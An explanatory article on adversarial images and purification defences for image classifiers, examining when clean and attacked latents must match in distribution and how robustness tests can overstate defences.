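# Matching clean and adversarial images in latent space: why purification depends on it and how to test it

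## What are adversarial images, feature extractors and purification?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that labels a picture as, for example, "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns the wrong label. These alterations work so reliably because the attacker computes them from the classifier itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained network correctly labels 94.78% of the test pictures when they are unaltered and 0.0% under attack, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers.

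The two main defences are adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures to make it more robust, and purification, which tries to undo the attacker's change before classification. Some purifiers work on features, the internal summary that a network computes from a picture. A recurring argument is that these purifiers can succeed only if clean and attacked pictures yield features with the same statistical distribution.

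### The attack and its budget

Write x for a clean picture, y for its true label and h for the classifier. To a computer x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, so a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) of the same shape, and looks for the one that does the most harm within a fixed budget ε (epsilon):

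maximise L(h(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, which training minimizes and which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the true label. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ. The attacked image is a(x) = x + δ, where δ is the change the attacker's search found. The search isn't guaranteed to find the true maximum, so accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

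The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. Some experiments limit the Euclidean length of δ instead, typically to 0.5 or 1.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for δ. Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss. At each step the attacker computes, for every colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, moves each value by a small amount α in the harmful direction, and clips the result back into the budget and the valid range (the operation Π below):

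xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ L(h(xₜ), y)) ]

In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) make training images using ten such steps of 2/255 each. Tests of a finished defence may use 200 steps.

Poorly chosen PGD settings make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack removes the choice by running a fixed set of four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD, one of which targets particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that researchers have run AutoAttack on more than 50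 models and that RobustBench uses it as its standard tool. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a system still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### From picture to label

An image classifier can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor, or encoder, f turns the image x into a shorter vector f(x), called the latent, and a smaller final part predicts the label from the latent. In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) use this division to describe how, under attack, a small error in the pixels grows as it passes through the network, until the latent has shifted towards the latents of a wrong class.

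Purification puts a further stage g in the chain. When g works on latents, the whole runs:

x → a(x) → f(a(x)) → g(f(a(x))) → h(g(f(a(x)))) = label

Stage g can be a map from latents to cleaned latents or a decoder that rebuilds a picture from the latent. The last stage is called h whether it takes a latent or a picture.

Pixel purification is a shorter chain, a(x) → g(a(x)) → h(g(a(x))), in which any feature extractor is part of h and runs after the repair. A pixel purifier can therefore use the whole attacked image, while a latent purifier can use only what f passed on. The best-known purifiers change pixels, but a pixel purifier can also use the latent. Shi and colleagues, for example, choose how to alter the pixels using a score computed from the latent, such as how well a decoder can rebuild the image from it. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes current purifiers in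 general, including pixel methods, as trying to shrink the gap between adversarial and clean samples in feature space.

Ideally, g would recover the clean image x, but Shi and colleagues point out that different clean images can lead to the same attacked one, so the problem has no unique answer. They relax the goal to accept any output that the classifier labels correctly. The defender cannot use this goal directly at test time either, because the true label is unknown. Every purifier therefore needs a substitute goal, and much of the field's history consists of attempts to find one.

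### How purification developed

The early purifiers, from 2014 on, were autoencoders, which are networks that compress a picture and rebuild it. They were trained to remove adversarial noise in the process. Defense-GAN (2018) replaced each input with the nearest picture that a generative network trained on clean images could produce. PixelDefend, from the same year, changed the input slightly to make it more probable under a model that assigns probabilities to pictures. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, between purifiers that project the input onto the surface where clean pictures lie and those that move it to where clean pictures are dense.

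Both 2018 methods lost much of their accuracy once attackers targeted the purifier as well as the classifier. The method of Shi and colleagues did even worse, with 4.56% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack of this kind, according to Dou and colleagues.

Many newer purification methods use diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise from them little by little. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, adds random noise to the attacked picture and then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. They proved that adding noise brings the clean and adversarial distributions closer together. Later methods steer the denoising towards what the classifier can recognise, or fine-tune the diffusion model on the classification loss, as Dou and colleagues do for the strongest version of their method.

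Adversarial training needs no substitute goal, because the defender has the labels during training. It chooses the network's weights θ (theta) to keep the loss low on the worst pictures the attacker can find:

minimise over θ the sum over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(h(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

In practice the trainer attacks the current network with PGD, updates the weights on the attacked pictures, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones. On ordinary pictures, their accuracy was on average 12.01 percentage points below that of the best undefended model, and 7.59 points below that of undefended networks of the same or a related design. With purification, the classifier usually avoids most of the extra training and accuracy loss, because the defender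 can put a purifier in front of an existing network. However, the purifier adds computation at test time. Dou and colleagues timed DiffPure at about 12 seconds for 32 CIFAR-10 pictures, and their own strongest purifier at about 30 seconds.

### How well the two defences do

No single leaderboard covers both. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, because these defences often fail against attacks designed for them and take more computation to test. That rules out most purifiers. Developers of purifiers mostly test them using PGD with "expectation over transformation" (EOT), in which the attacker runs the random purifier several times at each step and averages the gradients.

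These tests are weakest in how they compute gradients. A diffusion purifier runs many steps, and storing them all to compute an exact gradient takes a lot of memory, so many evaluations approximate it. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, repeated the test of DiffPure with exact gradients and found its robust accuracy was nearly 28 points lower than first reported. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

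| Defence | Date of result | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, best on RobustBench | 2024 | AutoAttack | 73.71% |
| Adversarial training, Huang and colleagues | 2026 | AutoAttack | 72.03% |
| Purification, DiffPure as first reported | 2022 | approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Purification, DiffPure as retested by Du and colleagues | 2026 | PGD variant with EOT, exact gradients | 42.75% |
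| Purification, Hoang and colleagues | 2026 | 20-step PGD, approximate gradients | 69.08% |
| Purification, Dou and colleagues | 2026 | 200-step PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 62.13% |
| The same purifier, Dou and colleagues | 2026 | AutoAttack | 75.83% |

The last two rows are for the same system. Its AutoAttack figure is higher than that of every adversarially trained model in the table, but Dou and colleagues cite evidence that AutoAttack overstates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. The 62.13%, measured on samples of 512 test pictures, is the better guide, and it puts purification more than ten points behind adversarial training. *TARO* (2026), a diffusion purifier from May, reports a higher figure of 88.56% in one of its PGD tests, which used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. After what happened to DiffPure, that test needs to be repeated with exact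 gradients before the result can be compared with the others.

Tests can also overstate the robustness of adversarially trained models. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists it at 73.10% under the best attack known against it, below the 73.71% in the table.

### The adversarial distribution depends on the attacker

Attacking clean pictures drawn at random produces a distribution of adversarial pictures. There is no single adversarial distribution, because a(x) depends on the search method, the budget and the model whose loss the attacker tries to increase.

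With the same purifier and budget, Hoang and colleagues measured 84.17% accuracy when the attacker used only the classifier's gradients and 69.08% when the attacker also took the purifier into account. Clean and attacked latents could match perfectly on images from the first attack and still differ badly on images from the second.

How well a defence works also depends on the kind of change. Blur, a pasted patch or a geometric distortion may alter pixel values by far more than 8/255 without changing what a picture means. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against these three changes on a set of German traffic signs. Accuracy averaged 43.2% with ordinary purification and 33.8% with standard adversarial training. It reached 70.8% with a purifier built for these changes, but the type of change had to be specified in advance.

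For this reason, a serious test uses an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the extractor, the purifier, the classifier and any detection test in front of them. The attacker's only limits are the budget and any random draws the purifier makes. Some tests also give the attacker those random numbers in advance, and Hoang and colleagues quote a result of 16.8% for a diffusion purifier in that setting.

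Let P be the distribution of clean latents f(x), and Q the distribution of attacked latents f(a(x)). Under an adaptive attack, Q depends on f in two ways, because f computes the latents and the attacker uses f to choose the images. Retraining f therefore also changes which images the attacker chooses. A defender who retrains f to bring Q close to P on existing attacked images has to attack the new extractor and measure how close Q is to P again.

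### Three distances between distributions

Three measures of the closeness of P and Q recur in the literature. In the formulas, p and q are the densities of P and Q, and z is a latent.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of latents. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz

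The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the ratio of a latent's likelihood under P to its likelihood under Q, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over latents drawn from P. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to a region where Q gives none.

KL(P ‖ Q) = ∫ p(z) log( p(z) / q(z) ) dz

If P is a heap of sand, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance the grains must be carried to turn it into Q, using the plan that makes this average smallest. A plan γ (gamma) pairs each latent u from P with a latent v from Q.

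W₁(P, Q) = inf over γ of the average of ‖u − v‖, with (u, v) drawn from γ

All three are zero when P and Q are the same distribution and positive otherwise, but their values can differ greatly for the same P and Q. If an extractor's latent is a single number, 0 for every clean image and 0.01 for every attacked one, then total variation is 1, its maximum, the KL divergence is infinite, and Wasserstein-1 is 0.01. In practice, only a finite sample of latents from each distribution is available, and the three also differ in how accurately they can be estimated from such samples.

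## Why would purification need clean and adversarial latents to have the same distribution?

The argument begins with how a defender trains a latent purifier. In the simplest design, g is a decoder. The defender passes clean pictures through the extractor f and adjusts g until it rebuilds each picture well from its latent, which means making this loss small:

average over clean x of ‖g(f(x)) − x‖

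The loss depends on the decoder g only at the latents of clean pictures. Two decoders could agree on all of these but decode the same attacked latent differently, one to a cat and the other to a truck. Their losses would be identical, so training on clean pictures cannot determine which is right. Neural networks are usually continuous, so an attacked latent very close to clean ones will produce a similar output. Farther away, continuity constrains the output less, and an attacker can search for latents that decode incorrectly.

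*Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) applies this reasoning to a purifier that has no encoder. The purifier searches for a latent from which a generative model can produce a picture close to the attacked one. The paper argues that the latents of attacked and clean pictures have different distributions, and that this difference can bring the adversarial noise back into the restored picture. The purifier therefore restricts its search to latents that yield clean-looking pictures.

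A decoder trained on clean pictures may give little help with other latents. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) tested such a decoder against backdoors, where an attacker has tampered with the extractor so that any picture containing a certain patch gets a misleading latent. The paper trained the decoder on 100,000 clean pictures, froze it, and adjusted each suspicious latent to reduce the decoder's reconstruction error. Strong adjustments stopped the attack from producing the attacker's chosen class, but the true class returned for at most 0.20% of the pictures. The tampered extractor may have discarded the true class, so this figure doesn't carry over to small adversarial changes. Still, the result shows that reducing such a decoder's error doesn't always move a latent to the right class.

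### If the latents match, the outputs match

If P and Q, the distributions of clean and attacked latents, are equal, then any kind of output is as common for attacked pictures as for clean ones. Let B be any set of outputs, such as all the pictures that the classifier labels as cats, and let A be the set of latents that g maps into B. The output falls in B exactly when the latent falls in A, and A has the same probability under P and Q.

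This holds for every decoder, however badly trained, including decoders that use randomness, as long as the attacker can't see the random draws in advance. But it concerns only how often each output occurs. Individual pictures can still get the wrong label, for reasons the next section explains.

### If the latents are close, the outputs are close

Exact equality is an ideal, so the useful question is how much a small difference between latents can matter. Write g#P for the distribution of the output g(z) when z comes from P. The first bound uses total variation:

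TV(g#P, g#Q) ≤ TV(P, Q)

This is the data-processing inequality. Applying the same operation to two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The total variation between outputs is the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over the sets of latents A that correspond to some set of outputs B. The total variation between latents is the largest value over all sets A, so it is at least as big. The KL divergence obeys the same inequality, and both versions hold for any g.

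The Wasserstein-1 distance needs one further assumption, because a decoder can stretch distances. A decoder has Lipschitz constant L if ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all latents u and v, so that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L. Then

W₁(g#P, g#Q) ≤ L · W₁(P, Q)

*Sinkhorn AutoEncoders* (2018) gives a short proof. Any plan for moving the probability mass of P to match Q also gives a plan for the outputs: wherever the first plan moves mass from u to v, the second moves the same mass from g(u) to g(v). Each move becomes at most L times as long, and the best plan for the outputs is at least as good as this one.

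Both bounds compare the decoder's outputs for attacked pictures with its outputs for clean ones. A defender also wants to know how far the purified pictures are from real clean pictures, and a decoder loses some detail even without an attack. Let r be its average reconstruction error on clean pictures, which is the training loss above. Pairing each clean picture with its own reconstruction gives a plan with average distance r, so the triangle inequality yields

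W₁(g#Q, clean pictures) ≤ r + L · W₁(P, Q)

The corresponding step gives nothing useful for total variation. If every reconstruction is slightly blurred, the total variation between reconstructions and real pictures can be 1, no matter how small r is.

Researchers have studied similar bounds for Wasserstein autoencoders, which are generative models trained so that their latents follow a chosen distribution. *Statistical Regeneration Guarantees of the Wasserstein Autoencoder with Latent Space Consistency* (2021) measures the remaining mismatch in total variation and derives a guarantee for the outputs. *Concurrent Density Estimation with Wasserstein Autoencoders* (2023) uses a Lipschitz decoder to bound how much reconstruction can amplify such a mismatch. If no two latents are more than R apart, then W₁(P, Q) ≤ R · TV(P, Q), so the Wasserstein distance between the outputs of a decoder with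 Lipschitz constant L is at most L · R · TV(P, Q).

### A worked example

Suppose the latent is a single number. Clean latents follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the attack shifts them to N(0.5, 1).

The two bell curves cross at 0.25, so their probabilities differ most on the set of values above 0.25. That set contains 40.1% of clean latents and 59.9% of attacked ones, which makes the total variation about 0.197. By the data-processing inequality, the frequency of any output event can differ between clean and attacked latents by at most 19.7 percentage points, whatever the decoder and classifier do. A classifier that labels everything above 0.25 as "truck" reaches that limit. With a cut-off of 3, the share labelled "truck" rises only from 0.1% to 0.6%. This limit applies to how often a label appears, not how often it is correct.

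The Wasserstein-1 distance between the latents is 0.5, because the optimal transport plan moves all the probability mass by 0.5. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, the output distributions are at most 1.0 apart, and the decoder g(z) = 2z reaches that limit. If a decoder with L = 2 also had an average reconstruction error of 0.3 on clean pictures, the distribution of its outputs for attacked pictures would be at most 1.3 from the distribution of clean pictures.

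Which bound is more useful depends on the latents. In the earlier example with latents of 0 and 0.01, total variation is 1, so the first bound allows any change, while the second keeps the outputs within 0.01 · L of each other. But for a deep network, L is hard to compute and can be very large.

### Must the latents match?

So far the argument shows that matching latents are sufficient for matching outputs. The claim that purification *must* have them needs the reverse.

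The reverse is true if g is one-to-one on the latents that occur, meaning that it never gives two of them the same output. Then g has an inverse on its outputs, and applying the data-processing inequality to that inverse gives TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(g#P, g#Q). Together with the first bound, this makes the two total variations equal, so the decoder's outputs have the same distribution only if the latents do. *Statistical Regeneration Guarantees* uses a related condition, requiring an invertible decoder to prove an exact version of one result.

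A decoder that maps different latents to the same output can reduce the difference between the clean and adversarial distributions. In the worked example, the map g(z) = |z| gives z and −z the same output, and total variation falls from 0.197 to about 0.058. In a more extreme case, the latent consists of two numbers, the attack changes only the second, and the decoder uses only the first. The outputs are then identical, even though the clean and attacked latents may not overlap.

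A purifier is meant to map a clean latent and the attacked latent of the same picture to the same output. A one-to-one map cannot do this if the latents differ. Classification doesn't even require identical outputs, since many different pictures of a cat get the label "cat".

Whether "must" is justified therefore depends mostly on how the defender trained g. A decoder trained to rebuild clean pictures in detail has to map different latents to different outputs, and its training data contains no examples of the differences an attacker causes. For such a decoder, matching latents are close to a real requirement. If the defender also trained g on attacked latents, it may learn which differences to ignore. "Must" is strictly correct only if the outputs have to match for every possible decoder, because one possible decoder returns the latent unchanged.

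### Purifiers that encode the attacked picture first

The problem arises in practice with latent diffusion models, the best known of which is Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses the picture into a latent, a diffusion network removes noise from the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. This design is attractive for purification because working on the smaller latents saves computation.

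*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) presents a purifier of this kind, and *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) develops the idea further. In both, the encoder processes the adversarial image before any purification.

Like DiffPure, most diffusion purifiers rely on added noise to bring the clean and adversarial distributions together, as Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah point out. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) illustrate this effect in pixel space in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*. They purified a clean picture and its attacked version 100 times each. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups of results were closer together when the purifier used 100 steps of noise instead of 50.

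However, noise removes the picture's content along with the attack. A diffusion model multiplies the latent by √ā and adds random noise with variance 1 − ā, where ā falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. In the worked example, clean latents stay at N(0, 1), while attacked ones move from N(0.5, 1) to N(0.5√ā, 1). At ā = 0.25, the total variation between them has halved to about 0.10, but only a quarter of the noisy latent's variance still comes from the original latent.

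With less noise, more of the attack survives. Both purifiers use a consistency model, a network trained to turn a noisy latent into a clean one in very few steps. By design, this network returns its input unchanged when there is no noise. Lei and colleagues show that as the noise shrinks, the difference between the network's outputs for the attacked and clean latents approaches the difference between the latents themselves, f(a(x)) − f(x). The purifier then behaves like the one-to-one decoder and passes on everything the encoder let through.

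Both teams respond by training the network on altered latents, so that it learns to merge them with clean ones. In DBLP, the training input at noise level t is

z̃ₜ = √āₜ · z + √(1 − āₜ) · n + cₜ · e

Here z is the latent of a clean image, n is random noise and e is an adversarial change. The weight cₜ is zero when there is no noise and rises to √ā at the highest noise level. The path the network learns therefore starts with the adversarial change and ends without it.

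The weak point is how training produces e, by searching for a change to the latent itself that makes the decoded image fool the classifier. A real attacker changes pixels, which changes the latent through the encoder. These changes may differ in size and direction, so the attacked latents at test time may be unlike any the network was trained on.

DBLP nevertheless does fairly well in its own tests. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is 58.4% when the attacker has a limit on the change to each colour value, compared with 42.20% for DiffPure. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it takes about 0.2 seconds per picture, compared with roughly 53 for DiffPure. Its accuracy there is 74.2% under 200 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. With the same budget and type of classifier, accuracy falls to 63.0% under ten steps of Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to shape the change,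 so the PGD test was well short of the worst case. These results fit the analysis above, since a network trained to merge latents doesn't need them to match beforehand. They don't show how DBLP would do against an attacker who targets the encoder.

### How fragile is the encoder?

The data-processing inequality applies to the encoder too, so the encoder cannot increase the total variation between clean and attacked pictures, but it can multiply distances. Most measurements of this come from research on protective perturbations, small changes people add to their pictures to stop image generators from imitating them. The altered pictures are adversarial images aimed at a generator instead of a classifier.

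Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, compared the largest pixel change with the largest latent change on a common scale. For three protection methods, the latent change could be about 10 times as large. They then attacked the latent directly, leaving out the encoder. Even with a budget nearly ten times the usual one for pixels, the diffusion network predicted the noise reasonably well. They suggest that its training on randomly noised inputs may explain this.

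A tenfold increase would force a purifier that relies on noise to add much more of it. Suppose one encoder gives attacked latents the distribution N(0.5, 1), as before, and a more fragile one gives N(5, 1). The total variation distance from the clean latents is 0.197 for the first encoder and 0.988 for the second. Adding noise brings the second down to 0.197 only when ā falls to 0.01, at which point 99% of the latent's variance is noise.

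Two studies from 2025 support the finding that the encoder is the weak part. Yang and colleagues ran PGD directly on the latents, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results, as is commonly done to make it imitate a particular person. The attack did far less damage than attacks on pixels, which can exploit the encoder. They also attacked a diffusion network that works on pixels and so has no encoder. Across 200 pictures, the attack disturbed some of the network's inner layers, but the disturbance had mostly faded by the output, and they call the network "extremely robust". These were small experiments, and the first gave the attacker a latent budget of only 16/255, much less than an attack could achieve through a fragile encoder. Xue and colleagues used a larger budget, so their version of the test is more convincing.

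Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, applied nine protection methods to pictures of faces, each with a budget of 16/255, and measured how far the latents moved. Every method moved them further than random noise with the same limit, so the size of the pixel change alone doesn't explain the effect, though the distances average only four pictures per method. They then fine-tuned the generator on a single picture until it memorised that picture, and found that the diffusion network could learn the distorted latents about as well as clean ones. They concluded that the problem is in the encoding.

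The encoder of a latent diffusion model produces a mean and a spread, and the latent is a random draw from the resulting distribution. *VOID* (2026) estimates a sensitivity of about 0.8 for the mean and 6.5 for the spread. A value below 1 for the mean seems hard to reconcile with a tenfold change in the latent, because a worst-case sensitivity measured on the same scale could not be lower than what an actual attack achieved. The 0.8 and tenfold figures probably measure different things, and neither is safe to use as a Lipschitz constant.

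One earlier result is evidence against this. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) attacked the parts of Stable Diffusion one at a time, changing the image's pixels to disturb each part's output as much as possible. It measured damage by the structural similarity between the pictures edited with and without the attack, which is 1 for identical pictures and lower when the damage is greater. Attacking the encoder gave 0.226, slightly less damage than random noise at 0.198, while attacking certain layers of the diffusion network gave 0.076.

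This shows that the attack that moves the latent furthest isn't always the most harmful, so a defender who measures only the distance between latents could misjudge which attack is worst. It doesn't show that the diffusion network is fragile on its own, because every attack still had to pass through the encoder.

For purification, the most direct evidence comes from *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024). They purified pictures that had protective perturbations, then had a generator edit them. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between the edited pictures and a set of clean ones, which is lower when the two sets look more alike. Without any perturbation, the FID was 166. The pixel purifier in the table, GrIDPure, is a variant of DiffPure.

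| Protection method | FID, no purification | FID, latent diffusion purifier | FID, pixel diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 297 | 300 | 200 |
| PhotoGuard | 375 | 385 | 220 |
| Mist | 372 | 380 | 230 |

The latent purifier slightly increased the damage from all eight perturbations that Xue and Chen tested, while the pixel purifier removed much of it. This comparison is biased towards the pixel purifier, because the perturbations targeted latent diffusion models. However, when Xue and Chen attacked pixel diffusion models directly in separate tests, they did almost no damage. At a budget of 8/255, FID rose from 44 to 178 for one version of Stable Diffusion, but only from 109 to 110 for a pixel model.

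A defender can avoid the fragile encoder by purifying the pixels instead, which takes more computation. Alternatively, the defender can try to make the encoder more robust, as *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) did for Stable Diffusion.

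## Why can the two distributions match and the classifier still be wrong?

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from trucks, which are equally common. The extractor gives every cat the latent −1 and every truck the latent +1, and the classifier labels negative latents "cat" and positive ones "truck". An attack then swaps the latents, so that every attacked cat has +1 and every attacked truck has −1. Half of the latents are still −1 and half are still +1, so the clean and attacked distributions are identical, but accuracy has fallen from 100% to 0%.

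This swap is consistent with the guarantee in the previous section, because the classifier still labels half of the pictures "cat", though those pictures are now the trucks. No purifier that works on latents can correct these errors either. An attacked cat has the same latent as a clean truck, so the purifier must treat them the same way, and if it corrected every attacked picture, it would get every clean one wrong.

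Real attacks tend towards such a swap because they move latents towards those of a wrong class. An exact swap is unlikely, since the attack would have to move every latent all the way to the other class, with equal numbers going in each direction. But partial swaps also cause misclassifications, and a defender cannot detect them by comparing only the overall distributions.

An extractor can also make the two distributions match perfectly by discarding all information. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an extractor that returns the same latent for every picture, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on two equally common classes. This failure is easy to notice because accuracy is just as poor on clean pictures. The swap leaves clean accuracy perfect, so the defender needs the true labels of attacked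 pictures to detect it.

### Three kinds of match

Let πₖ (pi) be the share of images in class k, Pₖ the distribution of clean latents in that class, and Qₖ the distribution of attacked latents in that class.

A pairwise match means that f(a(x)) = f(x) for every picture x. Clean and attacked latents then agree within any group of pictures, including each class, which gives a class-by-class match, Pₖ = Qₖ for every k. A class-by-class match implies an overall match because P is the sum of the πₖPₖ and Q is the sum of the πₖQₖ. The weights πₖ are the same in both sums because an attack doesn't change what a picture shows, but they can differ if the tester keeps only the successful attacks, since some classes are easier to attack than others.

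Neither implication works in reverse. The swap matches the distributions overall but not class by class. The distributions can also match class by class without each image matching its own clean version. Suppose half of the cats have the latent −0.9 and half have −1.1, and the attack exchanges these values. The cats' latents have the same distribution as before, but each attacked cat has a different latent from its clean picture.

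Exchanging latents among cat images doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier still labels every one of those latents "cat". But a decoder would return a different cat, which would matter to someone who wanted the original picture back.

### How much accuracy can change

For a fixed classifier h, let Aₖ be the set of latents to which h gives a label other than k. The error rate on class k is Pₖ(Aₖ) for clean pictures and Qₖ(Aₖ) for attacked ones. Both are probabilities of the same set, so they differ by at most TV(Pₖ, Qₖ). Averaging over the classes gives

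|error under attack − clean error| ≤ Σₖ πₖ · TV(Pₖ, Qₖ)

If a purifier g is placed in front of the classifier, Aₖ becomes the set of latents for which h(g(z)) differs from k, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. So if the two distributions match class by class, accuracy under this attack equals clean accuracy for any purifier and classifier.

In the swap, the total variation within each class is 1, and the error rises by 100 percentage points, the most the bound allows. If the attack exchanged the latents of only 30% of the cats and 30% of the trucks, the total variation within each class would be 0.3 and accuracy would fall to 70%. The overall total variation is zero in both cases. It can never exceed the class-weighted average of the within-class values, so a large overall value proves that at least one class has changed, but a small one doesn't rule out large changes within the classes.

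Swapping latents between classes is harder to hide when the classes differ in size. If 90% of the pictures are cats and the rest are trucks, giving every cat a truck's latent and every truck a cat's produces a total variation distance of 0.8 between the overall clean and adversarial distributions. To keep those distributions identical, the attack can swap the trucks with only an equal number of cats, which limits the error to 20%. In a balanced test set such as CIFAR-10, an attack could give each of the ten classes the latents of the next, which would leave the overall distribution unchanged and reduce accuracy to zero.

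The bound gives a condition that is sufficient for preserving accuracy but not necessary. If an attack moves every cat from −1 to −2 and every truck from +1 to +2, the total variation between the clean and adversarial distributions within each class is 1, but the classifier makes no mistakes. Requiring a match within each class can also be harmful. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a family of problems in which this requirement almost always excludes every informative extractor that supports a reliable prediction rule, even though using the raw input would work.

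Total variation ignores how far latents move, so a bound based on distance can be more informative. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, measure the robustness of a classifier by the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels wrongly. Write R(h, P) for this average over clean latents and R(h, Q) for the average over attacked ones. If the classes have the same shares in both, then

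|R(h, P) − R(h, Q)| ≤ Σₖ πₖ · W₁(Pₖ, Qₖ)

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. The proof takes the optimal transport plan within each class. If the plan pairs latents u and v, the distance from v to its nearest error is at most the distance from u to its nearest error plus ‖u − v‖. Averaging over all pairs gives one direction of the bound, and swapping u and v gives the other. Both latents in a pair must belong to the same class because a point that is an error for a cat may be correct for a truck. Sehwag and colleagues also show that no bound of this kind can be smaller in every case.

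In the swap, the decision boundary is at zero and the clean latents are at distance 1 from it. The attacked latents are already misclassified, so R falls from 1 to 0. The conditional Wasserstein distance is 2, while the ordinary Wasserstein distance is 0.

A small Wasserstein distance alone doesn't protect accuracy, because correctly classified latents may lie very close to the decision boundary. If every correctly classified clean latent is at least t away from the nearest latent that the classifier labels differently, the transport plan must move a latent at least t to make its label wrong. The error can therefore rise by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance divided by t.

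Sehwag and colleagues proved their theorem for a different purpose, to find out when a classifier trained on generated pictures will be robust on real ones. They trained a separate network on a million pictures from each of seven generators and attacked each network on real CIFAR-10 pictures. FID, which ignores class labels, was a poor predictor of robust accuracy. A generator with an FID of 12.96 led to 43.5% robust accuracy, while one with a much better (lower) FID of 4.61 led to only 32.4%.

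The paper's own measure, ARC, ranked all seven generators correctly. It trains a network to tell real from generated pictures while an attacker alters both, and records how quickly the network's accuracy falls as the attacker is allowed larger changes. Four times ARC is never more than the conditional Wasserstein distance. But ARC doesn't use labels either, so it would be zero in the class-swap example. The generators it ranked presumably did not swap classes, but an attacker may well do so.

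### The bound from domain adaptation

Some defenders justify an overall match with a theorem from domain adaptation, the problem of training a classifier on labelled data from one source and using it on data from another. The theorem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Here the clean latents are the source and the attacked latents are the target. With two classes, and for every classifier h in a chosen family H,

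error under attack(h) ≤ clean error(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d measures how well the family H can detect a difference between P and Q. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the clean latents and some share of the attacked latents, and d is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs. The last term, λ (lambda), is the smallest total of clean error and error under attack that any single classifier in H can achieve.

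Let h* be the classifier that achieves this smallest total. The proof has three steps:

1. If h is wrong on an attacked latent, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The error of h under attack is therefore at most the error of h* under attack plus the share of attacked latents on which they disagree.
2. This share is at most ½ d larger than the share of clean latents on which they disagree.
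3. Two classifiers can disagree on a clean latent only if one of them is wrong, so the clean share is at most the sum of their clean errors.

Adding these up gives the theorem, with the two errors of h* forming λ.

In the swap, the clean error and d are both zero, but λ is 1 because any label a classifier gives to the latent −1 is right for either the clean pictures or the attacked ones and wrong for the others, and the same is true of +1. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the error under attack is at most 100%. That bound comes entirely from λ, since the two terms that a defender usually tries to reduce are already zero.

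Ben-David and colleagues write that when λ is large, no classifier performs well on both domains, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to succeed. *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (2020) applies the theorem to clean and adversarial latents but assumes that one labelling rule holds for both, and then reduces only the clean error and the divergence. The assumption is reasonable for pictures, since a slightly altered cat is still a cat, but it can still fail for their latents.

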